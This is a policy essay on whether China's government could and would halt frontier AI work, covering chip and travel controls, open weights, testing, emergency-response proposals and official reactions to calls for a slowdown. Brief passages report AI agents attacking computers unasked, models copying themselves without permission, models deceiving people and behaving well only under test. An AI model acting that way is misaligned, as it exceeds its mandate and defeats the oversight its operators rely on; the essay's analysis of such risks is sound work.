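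China's planning commission, the NDRC, said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on the AI law, and repeated this on 3 November. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reports that the commission wants a comprehensive law, separate laws on data, compute and algorithms, and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a ‘Safety Valve’* (2026) adds that developers will have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies will get transition periods and "sandboxes" where they can experiment under lighter rules.

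Standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle could apply to training, which the 2023 measures do not cover. But the planned compute laws are meant to secure the supply of compute, so they are unlikely to require a permit for large training runs. The text may also be softened before it becomes law, as the 2023 measures were. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version of a recent regulation on AI companions also relaxed several requirements, though it strengthened protection for children.

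### Controls that keep AI in China

Beijing has acted more forcefully to keep AI engineers, companies and technology in the country than to make the technology safe.

By May 2026, some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. New State Council rules took effect on 15 September. Newtalk's *Beijing Widens Exit Limits on Technology Staff* (2026) reports that officials may stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The approval requirement is not a total ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects.

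The travel limits don't take anyone off a project, so they have probably not slowed development much. They could matter a great deal in a halt, because engineers in China would find it harder to take their work to California than engineers in the UAE would. The limits may also backfire. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers could leave China early in their careers, presumably before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

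Controls on chips have had a clearer effect. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. The aim was to create customers for Chinese chipmakers, but the push for Chinese chips may have slowed AI developers. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but the company could not complete a training run on them and had to delay its next model. Singer and Sheehan thought the delay might come from a shortage of high-end chips, which they linked to American export controls. Both explanations could be true, since a company with plenty of Nvidia chips would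 have lost less time when the Huawei ones failed.

The Manus case was about ownership. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the start-up, and officials investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. These measures did not require Manus to stop building agents, but they deprived it of a rich owner and left other Chinese founders with less hope of selling to an American company.

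The same report describes meetings in June and July at which the commerce ministry and the NDRC talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, another leading developer. Officials discussed several measures:

- limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including ones the companies had not yet released
- making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology
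- restricting who may fund AI start-ups

Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and feared that Washington might use it against China. The American government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's top models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. That order interrupted the use of frontier models more abruptly than anything Beijing is known to have done.

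On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology could be exported freely. One of its reasons for the controls was a safety concern, the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

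The public consultation on the proposal ended on 15 November. If the proposal becomes law, Chinese developers may lose some foreign business, but it would not limit what they can train at home. A ban on foreign access to the top models would hurt them more, because fewer paying customers would be left to cover the cost of the next model.

These measures steer the industry, but they also give officials information they would need to stop it. To restrict travel, officials have to know who the most important engineers are. Since October, exporters have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad. In Mann's terms, Beijing is increasing its infrastructural power over AI for reasons that have little to do with slowing it.

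### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies have published many of their best models as open weights, and Beijing cannot recall the copies. Phoenix cites a study by MIT and the AI platform Hugging Face in which Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of the world's downloads of open models over a year, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them.

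A halt would therefore leave the dangers of existing models roughly unchanged. It could still prevent more capable models, because greatly improving on Qwen would require a large cluster of chips, and the state can find such clusters in China.

Officials could also stop companies from publishing new weights. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a three-level system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technologies would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. A journal of China's highest court published a summary of the proposal. Companies have also begun to experiment with staged releases. AI Safety in China reported in September that a new version of Z.ai's GLM model was released this way.

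But government policy still favours openness. The October proposal exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. In November an NDRC official said that China would keep encouraging open AI development. Open models have won Chinese companies users all over the world, and a ban on them would hurt that adoption in a way that a ban on one company's product would not. A ban would also have to come before a model's weights were published, and a single employee who disagreed with the ban, or expected it, could upload them in a few hours.

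### Chips abroad and military laboratories

Chinese companies use some computing power outside China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. Beijing can't send inspectors into a data centre in Malaysia or cut off its power.

Alibaba's managers, and most of its engineers and revenue, are in China, so an order from Beijing to the company would also reach its work abroad. This is the main difference from Bitcoin mining, where an owner could ship the machines to Kazakhstan and leave the Chinese market altogether. The October proposal would also require licences, though simplified ones, when companies run their own computing centres overseas, and the commerce ministry should learn from the applications where those centres are. A small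 start-up that had moved its staff abroad would be much harder to control.

A regulator who relied on customs and sales records would not know about chips smuggled into China, but thousands of them in one building would still show up in the electricity bill. A company could spread them over many sites, as the miners did, but training would be much slower, because frontier training works best when the chips are close together with very fast connections between them.

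Military laboratories are probably the largest gap in oversight. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public, so the CAC never reviews models that the armed forces train for their own use. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the civilian ministries. Xi could order them to stop, but the agencies that regulate Alibaba would have no authority to check whether they had. Chinese discussion of AI safety tends to avoid the subject. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which experts from Chinese companies and institutes helped to write, calls military uses an important part of AI safety but excludes them from its assessment. Civilian state laboratories should be easier to control because they depend on government money, though the 2023 measures don't cover their unreleased models either.

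### Who can test for dangerous capabilities?

A government that wants to stop only the dangerous projects has to know which ones they are, but Chinese officials have mostly tested models for things other than dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, began building a new safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six themes as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A model could do well on all six and still be able to help someone design a biological weapon.

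Some Chinese institutions do test for such abilities. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with close ties to the government, examined 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often untrained people could get complete attack code from them.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, published a framework for catastrophic risks with Concordia AI, the organization behind the AI Safety in China newsletter. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and closer oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The laboratory judges how close a model is to this line partly by testing it on sets of biology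 questions. The framework is voluntary, but it shows that China has people with the skills to run such tests.

Chinese AI companies publish little about their testing. DeepSeek has reportedly checked whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release the results. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and by December 2025 none had done so. Eight of the 20 signatories, including some foreign companies, had published nothing by then.

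Foreigners looking for a Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute usually point to the China AI Safety and Development Association. It began work in February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris, and calls itself China's counterpart to such institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. Its members are existing universities and research institutes. It represents China in international discussions and brings companies together. In July 2025 it hosted the signing of updated safety commitments, which ask companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

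But the association can't demand access to a model or block a release. It has no large testing laboratory of its own, though members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. If a member found something alarming, it could warn the government, but there is no rule for what would happen next.

### Adding AI to the emergency-response system

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill that gap with a system China already has. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of disasters into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response (including rescue), and rebuilding. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring. In September 2025 TC260 issued a non-binding guide to emergencies involving generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

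Under the proposal, each frontier developer would have to write a safety policy before it could register a model. The policy would name several dangerous abilities beyond those of the current model and say what the company would do if a later model acquired them. For example, a company might set one threshold at the ability to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. It would test its models regularly, and if one reached the threshold, it would protect the weights better, restrict access and possibly have to hold back the release. To be registered, a model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, possibly tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

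The policies belong to the first two phases. For the third, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies cut off public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. Data-centre operators would watch for models that copy themselves without permission and could deny them computing power.

A February 2024 draft of the security standard already told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard are much narrower.

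*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such rules would suit the Communist Party because they are cheap and a catastrophe would hurt China's rulers too. It adds that the rules would make China's appeals for international cooperation more believable. According to the post, American leaders probably won't take those appeals seriously while China's frontier companies have worse safety practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

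China's agencies can move fast when they see a problem with software already in use. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and by March regulators had restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. They did not try to stop anyone from developing such agents.

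The proposal would give officials a reason to act before an accident, which they lacked with nuclear power and robotaxis. Its weakest point is that it ties the required tests to registration. Companies register a model when they want to offer it to the public, so a dangerous model used only for internal research might never be tested. A rule that applied during training would close this gap, but officials would need to know about large training runs as they happened.

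The system would also depend on companies reporting honestly. Zhang and colleagues accept that self-regulation can lead to underreporting, and they recommend investigations that look for causes without assigning blame. That would be a big change for Chinese regulators, whose campaigns have made companies afraid of attention. Voluntary policies have not proved reliable abroad either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

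The legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, in a package of changes to 15 laws. Xinhua's announcement of the package, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), mentions no new duties for AI developers.

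## What have China's leaders and advisers said about slowing AI?

The officials who control China's chips, electricity and travel permits probably wouldn't use them to stop AI companies without a signal from the leadership. Americans look for such signals too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that in discussions of AI safety he often hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. People who used this argument to defend American strategy to Thompson often began by admitting that they weren't experts on China.

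Xi Jinping has publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI, but he has not asked Chinese companies to slow down for the sake of safety.

### What Xi has said

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. It was the second on the subject, after one in 2018, according to DigiChina's forum. In the official account, translated by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

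ChinaTalk found these remarks more specific about safety than earlier policy statements, and possibly than anything Xi had said before. It also noted that the wording resembled documents that China's new AI safety association had handed out at the Paris summit that February. If this is not a coincidence, experts who worry about frontier AI can influence what Xi says.

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang had spoken the year before. DigiChina's forum on the speech interprets Xi's decision to appear as a sign of how much AI now matters to the government. The first of his four proposals was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" through innovation and open-source development. The second was to keep AI "always under human control", with the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems he had listed in 2025. He also said that governments must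 "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

In the Chinese text of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. He was therefore asking for safety work to keep up with AI, and did not suggest that AI should wait for it. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

The Chinese word for "loss of control", *shikong*, can also describe a skidding car or a riot. Xi may have had social disorder in mind, but his second proposal suggests that he was at least partly referring to machines that people can no longer control.

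### Other leaders and diplomats

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects similar statements going back to 2023. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025 Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

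Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made the official statement that comes closest to discussing a halt. In July 2023 Zhang told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and that mankind needs "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang did not say who should press it or when.

### Amodei's essay and China's reply

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese newspapers covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond.

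It did respond to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

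Amodei proposes three steps, and says that they do not mean an end to training or technical progress:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
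3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The essay also says America can slow down only as far as its lead over the Chinese Communist Party allows. To protect that lead, it recommends that Washington not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. It also calls for action against smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

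On 14 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about the calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development". This was clearly a rebuke, but he did not say whether China would ever agree to slow down.

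The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called Amodei's AI slowdown plan a "Cold War script", the best-known phrase from the dispute. Stan (2026) attributes the phrase to Beijing in the headline, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan also quotes China's commerce ministry as calling Amodei's essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI".

The Global Times then developed the theme with comments from experts. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that companies struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down but won't slow down themselves. Qi's article treats American politicians who oppose a moratorium as part of the same effort to contain China, so by its reasoning no American position on the pace of AI could be sincere.

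### The state security minister's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a magazine published by the CAC, China's internet regulator, carried an article on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen had presumably written it earlier, so it is probably a better guide to officials' own worries than the replies to Amodei. The Chinese text lists six risks:

- Hostile forces can use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
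- AI makes cyberattacks easier. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies can use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data when they use foreign AI products.
- Countries with a lead in AI restrict other countries' access to the technology.
- Opaque algorithms, misuse of data and automated decisions disrupt society faster than laws can adapt.
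- AI is changing warfare, as in the war between Iran and the American and Israeli forces.

Chen's list of six risks puts regime security first, as expected from the head of a ministry that protects the party's rule. The list doesn't include AI escaping human control, which Xi had mentioned as a danger two months earlier. People, often foreigners, cause most of the harms on the list, and slowing AI development in China would do little to reduce them. A slowdown could even worsen the second and sixth risks if American development continued.

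Chen's remedies are consistent with this. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring risks, more research on chips and software, and faster lawmaking. The laws would cover research and development as well as use, going further than the 2023 rules on public services. But the opening of the article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls AI a "strategic industry" and makes innovation the main driving force, with security as the minimum requirement.

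Rao (2026) covers Chen's article and the foreign ministry's reply together in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The two are compatible because a government can believe that a technology threatens its rule and still think that letting a rival have a better version is more dangerous.

### Rejection or scepticism?

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) disagree with early commentary that took the official replies to mean China had rejected cooperation on safety. They draw on the government's statements, the editorials that followed, reporting and analysis in China's technology and business press, and conversations with members of the country's AI policy community.

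They found that the official criticism was mostly about how Amodei had described China, with little about the merits of slowing down. The Global Times and China Daily objected in editorials that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use America's lead to set the world's rules. Much of the wider press coverage was factual, and the sceptics there tended to question Amodei's motives or doubt that a slowdown could work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing down as one response.

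Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that Chinese experts, much like their American counterparts, are mostly sceptical of a slowdown but have not rejected it. They also say the Chinese community is "in no way embracing" the idea. Evidence or a better proposal might still persuade the sceptics. Someone who doubts a slowdown is feasible, for example, might change their mind if inspectors could reliably verify it.

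The government's silence in June and July supports their reading of the official reaction. Other American executives had already called for slower development, but Chinese officials objected only when a call came with demands for tighter chip controls. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also attracted more attention, and Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed it.

The evidence about private opinion is weaker. Outsiders can't easily check what was said in private conversations, and people willing to discuss a slowdown with American researchers may be more open to it than their colleagues. Censorship might also make the Chinese press seem more hostile to a slowdown, or less worried about AI, than its readers are.

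### Scientists and advisers

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists have described the dangers of AI in much stronger terms than its politicians have. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of "causing the extinction of humankind", in both the short and long term. That year Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

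Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, warned in June 2025 of "existential risks" from AI. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said. Yao helps to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, and Xi's remarks that spring seem to have drawn on the association's language. Yao's position shows that the government tolerates such warnings and lets people who make them represent China abroad, but not that it agrees with them.

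Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. Gao's position is closer to rejecting a slowdown than to the scepticism Sheehan and Zhuang describe, because he objects to the restrictions themselves.

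Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes a growing group of Chinese officials, academics and journalists who worry about poor coordination, exaggerated promises and the effects on workers. Some think local governments are wasting money. None of these concerns is about losing control of AI. In July 2025, Xi complained that provinces were duplicating each other's projects. He objected to the waste rather than to any danger, but this may be the closest he has come to asking anyone to build less.

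### Whose words count most?

Chinese officials look to their superiors for guidance, so a sentence from Xi matters more than a speech by a famous scientist. The table lists speakers roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Speaker | Position | On the dangers | On the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 2025 and 2026 | Party leader | Unprecedented risks, possible loss of control | AI should run fast and steadily |
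| Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang, 2025 | Members of the Politburo Standing Committee | Reckless competition is a danger (Ding) | Global rules should come soon (Li) |
| Chen Yixin, 2026 | Minister of state security | Six risks, political security first | Innovation is the driving force |
| Zhang Jun, 2023 | UN ambassador | AI could become a runaway horse | People need a stop button |
| Guo Jiakun, 2026 | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Fear-mongering harms governance | Development should be open and inclusive |
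| Gao Wen, 2026 | Government adviser | AI should be trustworthy | Development is paramount |
| Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, 2023–2026 | Scientists in the AI safety association | Extinction (Zeng), deception (Yao) | Zeng signed a call for a pause |
| Global Times, 2026 | State newspaper | American companies exaggerate them | Slowdown talk is a plan to contain China |

The audience for each statement matters as well as the speaker's rank. Xi's Politburo remarks were instructions to officials, although the party published them knowing that foreigners would read them. The Shanghai speech was largely for foreign governments, especially in developing countries. Its only numerical promises were to them, including 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Guo was answering a reporter's question two days after a foreign businessman had criticized the party, an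 unlikely occasion for announcing a change of policy.

The same person can also sound different in different settings. MIRI's memo cites Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, for urging China and America in April 2025 to rebuild trust and address "the existential risks of AI". In the Global Times report on Amodei's essay, she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Someone who distrusts Anthropic may still want an agreement with Washington.

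### Which words led to rules or money?

Chinese officials can act on a phrase from the leadership within days. In December 2020, the market regulator began investigating Alibaba 13 days after the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement. The bureaucracy has responded much more slowly to Xi's statements on AI safety.

Xi's call for emergency systems has had some effect. Five months after the 2025 study session, a standards committee issued its non-binding guide to AI emergencies, and in October the legislature added an article mentioning risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law. His call was not the only cause, since the national emergency plan had included AI two months before he spoke. In September 2026, over 16 months after the session, Chen was still asking for a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings.

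Officials have acted on the demand that AI be "controllable" mainly by regulating what chatbots tell the public. Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed the required registration by the end of 2025. It argues that Beijing has shown that checks before release are compatible with a fast-moving industry. However, those checks mostly cover content and don't limit how capable a model can be.

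Calls for development have attracted far more money. The State Council issued its AI+ plan four months after the study session. Cowhig lists the plan's six main areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and making AI itself safe is not among them. The state has also set up the national AI investment fund and drafted the $295bn data-centre plan.

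Some of China's diplomatic promises have produced institutions. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi announced that it had been established in Shanghai. He said its work was to promote both development and governance, so its creation doesn't show that China is ready to accept limits on its own companies.

### Promising signals or cheap talk?

MIRI, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, reads the statements in its memo as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The number of senior speakers and their consistency over several years support this reading. Leaders who thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to raise it at a Politburo session.

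But the memo is a selection of encouraging quotations and leaves out Xi's call, in the same Shanghai speech, to seize a historic opportunity. It also predates the September dispute. Of its 12 entries, only the one about Zeng's signatures includes a call to pause AI development, and Zeng doesn't speak for the government.

The opposite reading is that the statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, because China gives up nothing by making them. China trails America at the frontier, so it would gain from rules that held America back. It can safely ask for a framework agreed through the United Nations because the negotiations would take years, and Chinese companies could keep building in the meantime. China gives up little even with the promise about nuclear weapons, since it remains free to use AI for almost everything else.

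Beijing's reply to Amodei's essay suggests that officials were not simply saying whatever might slow their rivals. If they had been, they might have welcomed the essay and urged American companies to slow down at once. They seem to have cared more about chips and about not accepting America's description of China. This doesn't show that their concern about safety was sincere.

Decisions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. For example, Lawfare notes that after Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, although they were better than the Chinese alternatives. Lawfare reasons that a country putting the most capable AI above everything else would have taken the chips. This is good evidence against an all-out race, but Beijing gave up some speed for self-sufficiency rather than safety. It wanted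 to create demand for Chinese chips, which could make the country's AI stronger later.

China could send an equally demanding signal about safety by letting outside evaluators work permanently inside its laboratories, as Anthropic has promised to do in its own. The evaluators could check what Chinese developers were doing before a model's release, which foreigners cannot do from Xi's speeches or through the present registration rules.

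## When would Beijing use its power against frontier AI?

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he repeated that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down, according to Channing Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Beijing has the means to stop most frontier AI work in China, but its leaders would do so only if they decided that continuing was more dangerous to them than stopping.

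### Reasons to hold back

An AI system that nobody could control would threaten the rule of China's leaders, as Tegmark argues, and some officials now take that possibility seriously. In September 2026, the day after the state security minister's article appeared, the CAC released an AI governance framework. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that it lists loss of control as a core risk, though it is guidance, not law. But this fear can lead to a halt only if the leaders expect the danger to come from Chinese models, because stopping Alibaba would not protect them if an American company lost control first.

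The party also distrusts organized power that it doesn't control. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) says that Chinese citizens' personal freedoms grew along with the private economy, but the authorities never tolerated independent organizing. A company whose AI outperformed human experts could become a more serious rival than Ant was. Yet officials dealt with Ant by changing who controlled it, and Ant still runs Alipay. They may do the same with AI companies. A national AI fund was among the investors when DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026. The party's distrust is therefore more likely to lead it to put officials on a company's board than to stop the company's training runs.

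Fear of job losses is the best-documented motive. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but several of his contacts independently attributed the change to public anger over robotaxis in Wuhan in 2024.

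Officials have begun to respond to the risk that AI will displace workers. The AI+ plan of 2025 called for assessments of how AI applications affect employment, and a later national standard set out how to do them, though they are not compulsory. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company broke the law by firing someone because AI could do the job. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such measures as a way to gain time by adding friction. He also reports a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run the NDRC, commissioned a study of the problem. If it is true, officials whose main job is to promote growth are now worried too.

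All these measures affect how companies use AI. Officials can freeze robotaxi permits or make layoffs harder without interrupting training runs. Unemployment would give them a reason to restrain training only if they expected the next model to replace workers too quickly for such rules to control.

### Reasons to press on

China's leaders have treated technology as the main source of growth since the late 1970s, and they now expect much of that growth to come from AI. The AI+ plan's targets for adoption of smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The leaders also tend to loosen controls when the economy is weak, as they did with the platform companies. But companies could probably meet the adoption targets with existing models, so a halt to frontier training would slow growth much less than a halt to all AI, at least for a few years.

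China's armed forces are unlikely to support a halt. They made the "intelligentization" of warfare a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds little evidence in their public doctrine that anyone favours restraint. An American lead strengthens their case for more AI.

Investors would lose money too. *Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Closed-Door Investor Meeting Leaks* (Lin Sinan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's June funding round raised over 50bn yuan (about $7bn). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20bn yuan, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested as well. In July the company was seeking more money at a valuation of about $71bn and preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. These investors might not protect DeepSeek, since Beijing stopped Ant's listing even though Ant had rich investors. But Beijing considered Ant's lending a danger to the financial system, whereas it wants DeepSeek's models.

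Cities have their own stakes in AI. CSET describes projects in Wuhan that aim to build general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems. According to DigiChina's forum on the latest five-year plan, the plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go, so local resistance may matter less in future.

China's leaders may also learn of a danger too late. A company that reports an alarming test result invites an investigation, and a city that passes on the report puts its own data centre at risk. Chinese developers usually worry less about dangerous capabilities than about politically sensitive content, which can ruin their business much sooner. In Zhang's account of Chinese regulation, leaders who learn of a problem late tend to overreact. If a danger is concealed, Beijing could therefore do nothing for a long time and then issue a very harsh order.

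### Why regime security points both ways

Leaders who fear for their rule have reason both to restrain dangerous Chinese models and to match dangerous American ones. A small team of programmers in California said that it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that such incidents have changed how Beijing sees AI. Officials could respond by limiting the hacking ability of Chinese models, but they could also demand a better one to find WeChat's weaknesses before foreigners do.

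The state security minister mostly preferred the second kind of response, since he wanted more research on Chinese chips and software. Lee thinks Americans debate how to weigh safety against speed, while China's main debate is over how to weigh control against speed. The state security ministry and the CAC lean towards control, and the NDRC and the industry ministry lean towards speed, though their work overlaps. More control can also lead to faster development, because leaders who are confident they can control AI have less reason to fear its spread.

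Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". A model that always gave the party's answers might look safe to a censor, but if it had learned to behave well only during tests, the censor's questions would not reveal that.

Some dangers would reach the leadership much sooner than others. The table gives a rough order, based on what the state already monitors.

| Danger | Who would probably see it first | When leaders might hear |
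|---|---|---|
| Banned content and fake videos | Censors and platform companies | Within hours |
| Protests over lost jobs | Police and censors | Within days |
| Data leaks and cyberattacks | Victims and security agencies | Days to months |
| A dangerous ability found in tests | The developer's own staff | When somebody reports it |
| Loss of control during training | Possibly nobody | Perhaps too late |

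Beijing is good at noticing public anger partly because its censors read so much of what people write. But that monitoring can't show them what happens inside a training run, so the dangers that would best justify stopping frontier AI are the ones China's leaders are least likely to notice early.

### When would China slow down alone?

China's best choice may depend on what America does. The table below shows hypothetical payoffs for China's leaders, where higher numbers are better. *d* is the harm they expect from China's own frontier work and could prevent by slowing that work.

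| | America slows | America continues |
|---|---|---|
| China slows | 3 | 0 |
| China continues | 4 − *d* | 2 − *d* |

If *d* is zero, China does better by continuing whether America slows (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 0). China would still prefer both countries slowing (3) to both continuing (2). If America's payoffs are similar, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each continues and both end up worse off than if both had slowed.

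China's best choice changes as the expected harm grows:

- If *d* is below 1, China continues whatever America does.
- If *d* is between 1 and 2, China slows only if America does. At 1.5, for example, continuing is worth 2.5 if America slows, which is less than 3. If America continues, it is worth 0.5, which is more than 0.
- If *d* is above 2, China slows even if America continues.

Beijing already checks chatbots' content without waiting for America to do the same, because it sees political content as a serious danger at home and loses little by checking it. But a catastrophe that American models would cause anyway adds nothing to *d*. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), published in the Global Times, argues that no "winner" of an AI race could escape the risks. That gives China good reason to want America to slow down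 too, but little reason to do so alone.

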